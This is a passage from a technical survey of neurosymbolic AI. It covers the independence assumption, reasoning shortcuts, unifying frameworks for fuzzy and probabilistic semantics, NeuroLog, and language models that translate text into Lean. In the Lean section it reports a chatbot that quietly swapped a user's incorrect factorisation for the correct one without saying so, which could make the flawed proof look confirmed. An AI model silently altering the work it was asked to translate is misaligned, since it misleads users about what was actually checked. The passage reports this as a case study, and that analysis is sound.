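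The second result is that the training loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys, only if the rule amounts to fixing each of a list of propositions as true or false. Digit addition doesn't meet this condition. With the label 1, certainty in either "0 and 1" or "1 and 0" gives a loss of 0, but any path from one to the other passes through distributions with a higher loss. With the label 8, there are nine such isolated points. A network that has settled on the wrong one can't reach the right one by small improvements on that example.

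Van Krieken and colleagues argue that training can still push the network towards certainty even if we remove the forbidden worlds afterwards, which is a common defence. If r and g are both 0.5, each of the four worlds has probability 0.25. Discarding the forbidden one and rescaling gives the other three 1/3 each, which seems a sensible expression of ignorance. But the loss at that point is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29, and the network can still lower it by becoming certain that one light is off.

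They also tested a more general network without the assumption, which had a separate output for each of the four worlds. It could represent any belief, including uncertainty, and its results were more varied, but training still pushed it towards certainty.

### Replies and a second example

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) objected that the 2024 analysis used only examples that obey the rule. They represented each light by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and also included pairs of ones with the label "rule broken". Two independent networks then learned to read almost every digit correctly, although no label identified an individual digit. A joint network with four outputs did worse, giving the same output for all three permitted combinations. When the researchers removed the examples that break the rule, the independent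 networks classified both lights as off for every input, much as the 2024 theory predicts.

They also argued that DeepProbLog is a full programming language, so its programs can make symbols depend on each other even if the underlying facts are independent. For the traffic light, a program could contain one hidden fact with probability 0.5, a rule that turns on red when the fact is true, and a rule that turns on green when it is false. Each light then has probability 0.5, and the two are never on together.

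*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) answered that the traffic-light test was too easy. The label "rule broken" occurs only with two 1s, so the network can learn from it what a 1 looks like and then work out the 0s. Van Krieken and colleagues replaced the rule with exclusive or, where the label gives only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 can then still predict every label correctly. All 20 of their independent networks learned to predict the label, but 11 learned the swapped digits with high confidence.

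Nothing in these data indicates which reading is right, so no method could reliably have found it. The criticism is that the network is confident in one reading anyway. A network that reflected the evidence would give "0 and 1" and "1 and 0" a probability of 0.5 each. A network that treats the digits as independent can't do this, because making each digit equally likely to be 0 or 1 would also give the correct label a probability of only 0.5.

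They then compared several networks on both problems. An autoregressive network predicts the second digit using its choice for the first, so it can represent dependence between the two digits. The "spreading" loss rewards a network for giving equal probability to every reading that fits the label. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

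| Network and loss | Traffic light: digits correct (%) | Traffic light: calibration error | Exclusive or: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9 | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, semantic loss | 99.9 | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, spreading loss | 88.8 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| Joint, spreading loss | 75.7 | 0.8 | 6.6 |

With the same loss, a more expressive network does no better on exclusive or (second row). The spreading loss fixes most of the overconfidence on that problem, but it makes the autoregressive network worse at the traffic light, where the data do identify the digits. Van Krieken and colleagues present this network as a success on both problems, which seems generous given the 11-point drop.

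The two sides of the argument about programming languages disagree less than their titles suggest. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that extra facts in a program can express dependence, but reply that shared benchmarks come with fixed programs to which nobody adds such facts. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) likewise calls independence "a modelling choice" and limits the negative results to systems that impose it. It also lists systems that represent joint distributions directly, including one that can learn which pairs of symbols depend on each other. The theorems therefore apply to a common design rather than to probabilistic semantics in general.

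The claim that learning can have a "sound semantics" also depends on the network being able to represent the right distribution. The circuit computes exactly what the semantics prescribes for the distribution it receives, but if that distribution is wrong, the resulting probability is wrong too.

### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

Neurosymbolic diffusion models are designed to represent dependence between symbols while keeping the efficient calculations that independence allows. A diffusion model is a network that learns to restore deliberately damaged data. Here the damage consists of hiding some of the symbols.

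To produce a reading, the system starts with every symbol hidden. The network predicts all the hidden symbols independently, keeps some of the predictions, discards the rest, and predicts those symbols again with the kept ones as additional input. In the exclusive-or problem with the label "different", it might first give 0 and 1 equal probability for each image and keep a 0 for the first. It can then predict a 1 for the second image with certainty. Although each step treats the symbols as independent, the finished readings can be "0 and 1" half the time and "1 and 0" the other half.

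The training data has no labels for the symbols, so the system generates a reading of the symbols that fits the known answer, hides part of it, and trains the network to restore it. A second loss term uses weighted model counting to check each component of the answer, and a third rewards the network for spreading probability over several readings. To make a prediction, the system samples several readings, applies the rules to each, and takes the most frequent answer.

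The model gets 92.5% of sums right for 4-digit numbers and 77.3% for 15-digit numbers, about the same as the other approximate systems. Van Krieken and colleagues expected no large gain on addition, since the digits don't depend on each other. The model outperformed earlier methods at finding the easiest path across a picture of a 30 × 30 grid, where the network has to estimate how hard each of the 900 cells is to cross. It succeeded in 97.4% of cases, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 80.9% for EXAL.

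They also used three problems whose labels don't determine what the symbols are. Two are variants of digit addition, and the third is to work out from a dashboard photograph what a car may do next. The comparison includes BEARS, which combines several independent networks to express uncertainty. In the driving problem, the symbol scores are F1 scores, which penalize both missed symbols and false alarms.

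| Problem and measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Half: digits correct (%) | 42.8 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| MNIST Half: calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| MNIST Even-Odd: digits correct (%) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| MNIST Even-Odd: calibration error | 81.0 | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| Driving: symbols (F1) | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Driving: calibration error | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

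The improvement on the digit problems is large, but better calibration did not always lead to better answers. On new combinations of digits, the model got 28.3% of the sums right in MNIST Half and almost none in Even-Odd. On the driving photographs, BEARS was slightly better on both measures in the table. The DeepProbLog figures come from the standard programs, and the researchers note that a modified program could have dropped the independence assumption.

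The digit results in the table also depend on a compiled circuit, which the system used to measure how many readings were still possible. Without it, the calibration error on MNIST Half rose from 4.6 to 37.9, about the same as for BEARS. The path-planning problem was too large for such a circuit, and that experiment did not measure calibration. The experiments therefore show that the model can handle large problems and can express uncertainty well, but not yet both on the same problem.

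## One framework for several semantics

CILP, Logical Boltzmann Machines, Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog each join a network to a logic in a different way, and each has its own argument for why the result is correct. The claim about "diverse logics" suggests a single method that accepts whatever logic the designer chooses. Since 2022, several groups have tried to state such a method precisely.

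### Semantic encoding

Odense and Garcez ask what it means for a network to encode a theory correctly. Their answer compares two sets of interpretations, where an interpretation gives a truth-value to every proposition. The first set contains the models of the theory. The second comes from the network, in three steps:

1. Let the network run from every possible starting state, and collect the states it ends up in. If it keeps cycling through several states, all of them count.
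2. Translate each of these states into the interpretations that fit it. The rule for doing this is the encoding function. In the simplest case, each visible unit stands for one proposition. Hidden units have no meaning of their own, so two states that differ only in their hidden units must have the same translation.
3. Combine the results into one set. This step is the aggregation, and in practice it is either a union or an intersection.

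The network is a "neural model" of the theory if the combined set contains at least one interpretation and all its members are models of the theory. To be a semantic encoding, the network must also represent enough models that a formula follows from the theory exactly when it is true in all the network's interpretations.

A small example is the theory "A if and only if B". The network has one unit for A and one for B. Each has a bias of 2, a connection of −1 to itself and a connection of −1.5 to the other, and it switches on if its total input is at least 0. If both units are off, each receives 2 and switches on. If both are on, each receives 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and switches off. If only one is on, both are on at the next step. The network therefore alternates between "both true" and "both false". Together, these states give both models of the theory, so the network is a semantic encoding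 even though it never settles. A network that always ended with both units on would only be a neural model, because A would always be true in its final state but does not follow from the theory.

The definition needs intersection when a single state describes only part of the world. Odense and Garcez give an example with four individuals and two properties that always occur together. Two units identify an individual by which of them are on, and two more show whether that individual has each property. Each state describes one individual and leaves the other three open, so describing everyone takes all four states. Four units can cover eight propositions in this way. If the identifying units hold real numbers, there is no limit on the number of individuals, whereas a network with one unit per proposition can't represent an infinite domain.

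Degrees of truth fit the definition when they appear inside statements that are either true or false, such as "the degree of A is between 0 and 0.1". If that statement is true, the degree of "A or B" is between 0.4 and 0.5, and "or" takes the maximum of the two degrees, then the degree of B is between 0.4 and 0.5.

According to Odense and Garcez, the definition covers fixed-point networks like CILP, energy-based networks, several probabilistic systems and Logic Tensor Networks. It does not cover rule extraction or hybrid systems, and Odense and Garcez leave chaotic networks to future work. For systems that put the logic in the loss function, the usual claim is that the network encodes the theory as the loss tends to zero, so a network that stops training with a loss above zero only approximates an encoding.

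The weak point is the encoding function. If it is unrestricted, any consistent theory has a semantic encoding in any network with a single stable state, because the designer can declare that this state stands for all the theory's models. Odense and Garcez compare this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every physical system implements every automaton if the mapping between them can be chosen freely. They therefore expect the encoding function to preserve some structure, for example by using one unit per proposition, but the definition does not specify which structure. A proof of semantic encoding is informative only if the encoding function is natural, which the designer has to judge.

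### ULLER and the classical limit

ULLER, the common language from the dice example, separates what a formula says from how a system evaluates it. In van Krieken and colleagues' version of digit addition, T is the training set and f is the digit network:

∀x ∈ T (n1 := f(x.im1), n2 := f(x.im2) (n1 + n2 = x.sum))

The sign := introduces a name for a network's output. The program doesn't mention probabilities or degrees of truth, so a user can write it once and choose among four semantics:

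- The classical semantics takes the network's most probable output and treats it as certain.
- The probabilistic semantics goes through all possible outputs and adds up the results, weighted by their probabilities.
- The fuzzy semantics treats the same probabilities as degrees of truth. It computes the degree to which some output makes the rest of the formula true.
- The sampling semantics draws an output at random and evaluates the formula classically. Repeating this gives an estimate of the probability.

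Van Krieken and colleagues use the classical semantics as a standard for the others. They replace every network with one that is completely certain of its most probable output. A semantics is "classical in the limit" if it then gives every formula its classical value. They prove that the probabilistic and fuzzy semantics have this property. Sampling has it too, because sampling from a completely certain network always gives the same output.

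The fuzzy proof requires a t-norm for "for all" as well as for "and". Logic Tensor Networks use averages instead, so a single certain exception does not make a "for all" statement completely false. They therefore lack the property, even though van Krieken and colleagues describe their own fuzzy semantics as closely related to Logic Tensor Networks. DL2 and STL can't satisfy the definition as written either, because their values for true and false are not 1 and 0.

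The property says nothing about networks that are still uncertain, which is the condition in which they learn.

### One formula, four values

The earlier example of two images labelled with the sum 1 shows how large the differences can be. The network assigned the first image a probability of 0.7 for 0 and 0.3 for 1, and the second image 0.4 for 0 and 0.6 for 1.

| Semantics | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Whole formula |
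|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54 |
| Gödel | min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6 | min(0.3, 0.4) = 0.3 | max(0.6, 0.3) = 0.6 |
| Product | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.42 + 0.12 − 0.42 × 0.12 = 0.49 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the network were certain of "0 and 1", all four values would be 1, and if it were certain of two zeros, all four would be 0.

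The product value is lower than the probability because its "or" subtracts an overlap between the two readings, even though an image can't be both a 0 and a 1. The fuzzy formula doesn't account for this. The two values would agree if the readings were independent.

For training, the slopes matter more than the values. They show how fast the value of the formula rises with each of the network's outputs:

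| Output | Probabilistic | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image is 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |
| First image is 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Second image is 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Second image is 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |

All four semantics favour the reading "0 and 1", which the network already scores higher. The Gödel version corrects only the output for the second image, because its degree, 0.6, is the smaller of the two in that reading. The Łukasiewicz version corrects the outputs for both images equally and gives no support to the other reading. The probabilistic and product versions give some support to both readings, so later examples can more easily shift the network to the other one.

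The contrast is sharper for an untrained network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. The probability of the sum 1 is then 0.02, the product value is almost the same, and the Gödel value is 0.1. The Łukasiewicz value and all its slopes are 0, because 0.1 + 0.1 is far below 1. The same is true for every other label, so a network in this state would learn nothing with this semantics. The Łukasiewicz semantics is classical in the limit, but training may never get the network near that limit.

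### Logic times belief

De Smet and De Raedt propose a definition of neural-symbolic inference that is meant to cover fuzzy and probabilistic systems alike:

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a formula and ω is an interpretation. The logic function l gives the formula's value in that interpretation, and the belief function b, which usually contains the neural network, gives the interpretation a weight. The integral adds up the product of l and b over all interpretations, and m specifies how to count or measure them.

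For the two digits, there are 100 interpretations and the integral is an ordinary sum. The logic function is 1 for the two interpretations in which the digits add up to 1, and 0 for the other 98. The belief function gives those two the weights 0.42 and 0.12, so the result is 0.54. With fuzzy semantics, there are infinitely many interpretations, because each proposition can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. A system like Logic Tensor Networks puts all its belief on the single interpretation given by the network's outputs. The integral then returns the formula's degree of truth for those outputs, which is 0.6 with the Gödel operators.

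Writing both kinds of system in this form shows that a system can fall between them. NeuPSL, which is based on Łukasiewicz logic, distributes belief over many fuzzy interpretations and can compute an average degree of truth.

De Smet and De Raedt list 26 systems that they regard as instances of the definition, and argue the case in detail for seven. Some tasks don't fit the definition directly. For example, finding the most probable interpretation requires a maximum on top of the sum. The definition covers inference but not how a system should learn.

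The definition is broad enough to cover almost any number that a program computes from a network's outputs, if we put all the belief on those outputs and call the program the logic function. De Smet and De Raedt do not require the semantics to be logical, and their list includes two systems in which neural networks serve as the semantics. They acknowledge that this raises the question of what makes a system "really symbolic". Fitting the definition is therefore no evidence that a system's inferences are sound.

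De Smet and De Raedt's approach also differs from semantic encoding because it keeps a logical part and a neural part, and describes how the two combine. In Odense and Garcez's semantic encoding, the network itself represents the theory.

### DeepLog's comparison

DeepLog turns this definition into software. Derkinderen and colleagues label each part of a formula with the kind of value it has, such as true or false, a probability, or a degree of truth. The label also determines which operations "and" and "or" stand for. Replacing the true-or-false structure with a fuzzy one changes the semantics but leaves the rest of the model the same. The software evaluates the formula as a circuit, through which the networks can be trained.

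This makes a controlled comparison possible. In one task, Visual Sudoku, a system must decide whether a completed 4 × 4 grid of handwritten digits obeys the rules of Sudoku. Derkinderen and colleagues used the rules in two ways. In the first, a network reads the digits and the system applies the rules to them to compute the answer. In the second, the rules appear only in the loss, as a penalty for inconsistent predictions. The scores are average precision, which measures how well a system ranks valid grids above invalid ones. All figures are medians of ten runs.

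| Logic | Rules compute the answer (%) | Training time (seconds) | Rules only in the loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 99.7 | 54 | 52.7 |
| Product | 99.7 | 115 | 52.3 |
| Gödel | 99.2 | 44 | 58.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 50.0 | 9 | 51.7 |

A network without any rules scored 52.7% after about two seconds of training.

When the rules compute the answer, three of the four logics do almost equally well, but Łukasiewicz logic fails completely, probably because its gradient vanishes. In a valid grid, 56 pairs of cells must contain different digits. If the formula joins these conditions with the Łukasiewicz "and", its value is zero unless their average degree of truth exceeds 55/56, or about 98%. A network that has not yet learned the digits falls far below this threshold.

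The position of the rules mattered more than the choice among the other three logics. With the rules only in the loss, no system scored above 60%. That comparison may be unfair to the loss-based systems because Derkinderen and colleagues did not adjust the weight of the rules relative to the labelled examples. They present the results as a demonstration of the software, not as a final answer about which approach is best.

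They also tested hybrids that combine probabilities with degrees of truth. When the hybrid used the product operators and the rules computed the answer, the median was 99.0%, but about a quarter of the runs ended near 51%. The Gödel hybrid scored 50.3%, although purely fuzzy Gödel logic had scored 99.2%. Changing one component of a modular system can therefore stop it from learning, even when every combination is well defined.

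### A common rule for connecting components

*Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, by Fenske, Romero Schellhorn and colleagues, presents the most abstract of these frameworks. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how operations of many kinds can be chained together, but digit addition is enough to show the main idea.

Addition takes two digits and returns a number. To make training possible, the network returns a probability distribution over the ten digits for each image instead of a single digit, and ordinary addition can't accept a distribution. The framework solves this with a structure called a monad, which supplies two things. The first is a way to treat a definite value as a special case of an uncertain one, here as a distribution that gives one number the probability 1. The second is a rule for passing uncertain values to the next operation. For probabilities,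 the rule is to carry out the operation on every possible input and weight each result by the probability of its input, which gives the sum 1 the familiar probability of 0.54.

The same scheme works for other kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a network returned a set of possible digits, {0, 1} for the first image and {1} for the second. Adding every combination gives {1, 2}, so the statement "the sum is 1" may be true or false. This leads to a logic with the three values true, false and undecided. If a network may also return an empty set, the logic needs a fourth value for statements that are neither true nor false. For continuous quantities such as temperature, the weighted sum becomes an integral.

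A designer specifies a semantics by choosing the kind of data the components share (the monad), the basic truth-values, and the laws that the truth-values must obey. In fuzzy logic, the truth-values are degrees from 0 to 1 and the components share plain values. In probabilistic logic, the truth-values are true and false and the components share distributions.

The framework can show when two components don't fit together. If one returns a distribution and the next takes a plain value, the designer has to add a conversion. The framework also makes systems easier to compare. Fenske and colleagues write out what Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog compute for digit addition, and the formulas are closely related. DeepProbLog adds up the products for all pairs of digits that fit the label. Logic Tensor Networks take an average of the same products, with an exponent p that gives large values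 more weight. For the sum 1 and p = 1, the result is 0.27, half of DeepProbLog's 0.54. With p = 2 it is 0.31, and even a network that assigns probability 1 to the right digits reaches only 0.71, because only one of the two possible pairs is true.

The common structure shows that fuzzy and probabilistic semantics are comparable. Fenske and colleagues say it resolves the debate over which is better suited to the field, but it can't show which works better because both fit it. Its laws for truth-values are also weak. For instance, the product satisfies them, even though it allows "p and p" to differ from p. The framework covers only logics, so it excludes systems whose symbolic part is an automaton or an ordinary program.

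### Guarantees and costs

Fenske and colleagues also classify systems by whether their inference is exact, and the results differ among systems that share the common form. They call DeepProbLog's inference exact but its training approximate, because gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best weights. Scallop, which is also based on logic programs, derives facts exactly but combines probabilities approximately. They call inference in Logic Tensor Networks approximate because degrees of truth only approximate classical logic. This seems to conflict with their own definition, by which inference is exact if it computes the value that the chosen semantics prescribes, as Logic Tensor Networks do. Whether these networks count as exact depends on which semantics we take as the standard, and the framework allows either choice.

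The amount of computation inference takes can vary even when the semantics stays the same. Derkinderen and colleagues give the example of a rule for adding two digits. Writing out this rule for every combination of two digits and a sum produces 1,900 instances, but a proof search uses only five to answer a question about the sum 4. For longer numbers, a program that carries digits from one position to the next has a much smaller circuit than one that treats each number as a whole.

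Methods for speeding up computation also depend on the laws of a particular logic. Compilation lets a probabilistic system avoid adding up possible worlds one by one, but it relies on properties that fuzzy logic lacks. A fuzzy system can evaluate a formula without compilation, but it can't use compilation to recover the probability. DeepLog does not yet find such simplifications by itself, and Derkinderen and colleagues describe finding them for arbitrary formulas as an open problem. A designer who switches to another logic can therefore keep the formula and much of the software, but needs a new correctness proof, a test of whether the network learns, and an efficient way to compute the answer.

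## Keeping the logic in a separate module

A designer can avoid much of this work by keeping the logic in a separate, ordinary program. A neural network converts raw data, such as pictures, into symbols, and the program draws conclusions from them. Tsamoura and Michael (2020), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, propose such a system, NeuroLog, in which neither part depends on the other's internal workings. They write that the logical part can have "any choice for syntax and semantics", provided that it supports deduction, which computes the output for a given input, and abduction, which finds the inputs that would produce a given output.

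Abduction makes training possible. A logic program usually has no gradient, but it can list every input that would have produced the right conclusion. This list is a propositional formula, so the network can learn from it through semantic loss.

### A chess board with three pieces

Tsamoura and Michael's running example is a form of chess on a 3 × 3 board with a black king and two white pieces of different types. The network receives a picture of each square. The only label is the state of the black king: "safe" if it has a legal move, "mate" if it is in check and has none, and "draw" if it has none but is not in check. The program contains the rules of the game and several constraints, such as that two pieces can't share a square and that the kings can't stand next to each other. These constraints allow 6,160 boards, so a label fits about 2,000 of them on average.

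For each square, the network has eight outputs, one for "empty" and one for each of the seven kinds of piece. Training on one example has five steps:

1. The network reads the nine pictures and produces 72 numbers.
2. The program abduces every board that would explain the label.
3. The system joins these boards with "or" into one formula.
4. It computes the formula's semantic loss from the network's outputs by weighted model counting.
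5. Backpropagation updates the network.

Suppose the board has a white queen at (1,1), a white bishop at (3,1) and the black king at (2,3). The king can move to (3,2), so the label is "safe". If the bishop were replaced by a rook, the rook would attack (3,2) and the position would be a draw. A knight in the bishop's place would put the king in check, but the king could escape to (3,2), so the label would still be "safe".

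Now suppose the network's output is certain except for the piece at (3,1), where it gives 0.4 to "rook", 0.3 to "bishop" and 0.3 to "knight". If we treat these as exclusive alternatives, the boards that fit the label have a total probability of 0.6, and the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Training raises the probabilities of "bishop" and "knight" equally and lowers that of "rook". To learn to tell a bishop from a knight, the network needs other boards on which the two pieces lead to different labels.

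When it answers a question, however, the system takes only the most probable reading of each square and passes the resulting board to deduction. In the state just described, it would read a rook and answer "draw", even though "safe" has a probability of 0.6. DeepProbLog would favour "safe", because it adds up all the readings when it answers as well as when it learns.

If a reading breaks a constraint, for example because it contains two black kings, deduction returns an error symbol instead of an outcome. This catches some of the network's mistakes, but not a bishop misread as a knight, because the resulting board is legal.

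### One explanation or all of them

Listing every explanation can be slow, so NeuroLog can also keep only those closest to the network's current reading. If the network reads a bishop at (3,1) but the label is "draw", the smallest correction is to change the bishop to a rook, and training uses only that corrected board. But a wrong reading can fit the label by chance. If the network mistakes the bishop for a knight but still gets the label "safe" right, training reinforces the mistake. After 1,000 training steps, this version was correct on 51.1% of test boards, compared with 73.9% for the version that uses all explanations. By the end of training, it reached 92.7%, compared with 94.1%, and took about 60% as long.

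Abductive learning, a method from 2019, uses a single explanation for each example. It hides some of the symbols the network has recognized, uses abduction to find replacements consistent with the theory and the label, and trains the network several times on the revised set of symbols.

Tsamoura and Michael compared NeuroLog with abductive learning, DeepProbLog and NeurASP. NeurASP resembles DeepProbLog but uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming based on stable models. Each system learned from 3,000 examples in each of ten runs. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the training time in seconds.

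| Task | NeuroLog | DeepProbLog | NeurASP | Abductive learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rows and columns of a 2 × 2 grid of digits | 91.7 (531) | 88.4 (1,035) | 89.5 (356) | 75.5 (1,524) |
| The same grid with an unknown operation (+, − or ×) | 90.8 (565) | 86.9 (8,982) | Timed out | Timed out |
| Decide whether a five-symbol equation is valid | 95.0 (307) | 95.6 (4,203) | 94.8 (193) | 79 (1,904) |
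| Evaluate a three-symbol expression | 95.0 (472) | 93.4 (1,649) | 27.5 (125) | 69.7 (1,903) |
| Evaluate a five-symbol expression | 92.2 (900) | Timed out | 18.2 (217) | 6.1 (2,440) |
| Decide whether a path crosses a 6 × 6 grid of road signs | 97.2 (2,576) | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| Chess | 94.1 (3,576) | Not supported | Timed out | 0.3 (9,436) |
| Chess with the occupied squares given | 93.9 (964) | Not supported | 19.7 (787) | 44.3 (7,527) |

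NeuroLog and DeepProbLog are within four percentage points of each other wherever both finished. We would expect this, since both learn from the total probability of all the readings that fit a label. But DeepProbLog took about two to sixteen times as long to train, and it could not run the chess tasks because its language does not readily support the constraints.

NeurASP was the fastest system on several tasks, but its results depended heavily on the network's random starting weights. On three-symbol expressions, its runs ranged from 15% to 94%.

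Abductive learning did worse as the number of possible explanations grew. Its accuracy fell from 69.7% to 6.1% when expressions grew from three symbols to five. In chess, its accuracy rose from 0.3% to 44.3% when the researchers supplied the positions of the pieces. In the example above, knowing the three occupied squares reduces the possible boards from 6,160 to 90, which makes a single chosen explanation much more likely to be right. The 0.3% score is far below what guessing among three outcomes would give, probably because most of the network's readings broke a constraint and so produced no outcome.

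These results are good evidence for using all the explanations, but weaker evidence for the modular design, because DeepProbLog uses all of them too. Tsamoura and Michael also wrote the rules for every system themselves, and they used simple images of digits, mathematical symbols and road signs, with digits representing the chess pieces.

### How free is the choice of logic?

The network learns only from the list of explanations for each label, without access to the theory itself, so two theories with the same lists would train it in the same way. The theory can therefore be written in any syntax. In one version of the chess task, for example, part of the program is a procedure rather than a set of logical rules.

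Producing the lists can be slow, however. Tsamoura and Michael note that deciding whether a label has any explanation is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and that counting or listing the explanations is harder still. They save computation by storing each list for reuse. This works well for chess, where three lists serve the whole training set, but it would not work for adding two 15-digit numbers. The sum 999,999,999,999,999 alone has 10¹⁵ explanations, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible sums, so the system would rarely reuse a list. If the logic module is a black box that returns only a list of explanations, the system also can't use the shortcut of adding one digit position at a time.

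Semantics with intermediate values cause a different problem, because an input is either on the list or not. Suppose a theory gives an alarm a probability of 0.9 after a burglary and 0.01 otherwise. If the network gives a burglary a probability of 0.3, the probability of an alarm is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.277. A list can't express this. If it contains every case in which an alarm is possible, it includes both "burglary" and "no burglary", so the formula is always true and the network learns nothing. If it contains only "burglary", training treats every alarm as proof of a burglary. The designer could add the two sources of chance to the list as extra facts, but the program would then have to supply their probabilities too, and deduction and abduction don't provide those.

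With a fuzzy theory, the designer would have to choose a threshold, such as 0.5. An input that supports the label to degree 0.51 would then count as much as one that supports it to degree 0.99.

NeuroLog always trains with semantic loss, whatever logic the program uses to compute answers, so it also has the problems of the independence assumption. The claim about "any" semantics holds for theories that give a definite yes or no for every input and whose explanations the program can list. For other theories, the designer can still choose the semantics of the answers, but the network learns under a different semantics.

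### Language models and solvers

A language model, a neural network that produces text, can take the place of the image network. It translates a question into formulas or a program, and a solver or interpreter computes the answer. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, count such systems as neural-symbolic and see value in handing part of a task to a component with an explicit semantics. They add that reliability also depends on how the model selects tools and combines their results, and that both steps are often brittle. In a long task, an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

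The interface is also much wider than in the chess example, where the designer fixed in advance the 72 statements the network could make. A language model can write any formula the solver's language allows, including one about the wrong thing.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the sentence "There are infinitely many odd numbers among the natural numbers." The target language is Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Suppose the language model replaces "odd" with "prime" by mistake:

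| Stage | Correct translation | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | For every n there is an odd number greater than n | For every n there is a prime number greater than n |
| A possible proof | Take 2n + 1 | Take a prime factor of n! + 1 |
| Verdict | Accepted | Accepted |

Both formulas are true and both proofs are valid, so Lean correctly accepts them. Its soundness guarantees that an accepted formula follows from the axioms, but the English sentence is not part of Lean's input, so Lean can't check that the formula has the same meaning.

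In this case the user still ends up with a true belief. With a solver that answers questions, the same kind of mistake can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a text states that only members can vote and that Ann can vote, and the user asks whether Ann is a member. With the correct rule, "member ← can vote", the solver answers yes. If the language model writes "can vote ← member" instead, the solver reports that Ann's membership doesn't follow, which is correct for the rule it received.

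### What a proof checker can miss

An accepted proof can also differ from the argument it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot based on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They also gave it an incorrect proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, which could mislead a user into thinking the original proof was correct.

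Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how the language model revises its translation until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. No step compares the formal proof with the written one, so a translation that repairs or replaces the written argument still counts as a success.

Errors in definitions can also be harder to see. For example, there is no "smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers", because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function turns the meaningless description into the number 0, and Lean then accepts ordinary algebra about it.

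Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide in general whether a definition of this type, based on polynomial equations, picks out a number. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. But the theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show how often translations of ordinary texts go wrong. A person following a fixed procedure would also face the same limit.

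Their evidence on ordinary texts consists of individual checks. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. For one book, it claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. In an online discussion among Lean users, Jack McCarthy could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Another participant, Brian Nugent, looked at a book on algebraic geometry, of which Meta's system had proved about 60%. He found that the system had proved the results already in Lean's main library and failed on all the others. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems.

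These comments cover at most two of the 26 books, and neither man was trying to estimate a general error rate. But the comments show that the share of statements a specialist accepts can be much smaller than the share reported as translated.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found differences. One estimate in the written proof requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. For another estimate, about pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

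Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the proofs are distinct, the computer has checked only the Lean proof, which hardly anyone can read, and mathematicians still have to check the written one.

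On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

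Proof checkers are good at finding mistakes such as sign errors, since they can't accept a step that doesn't follow. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland is therefore most worried about the proofs without a Lean check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

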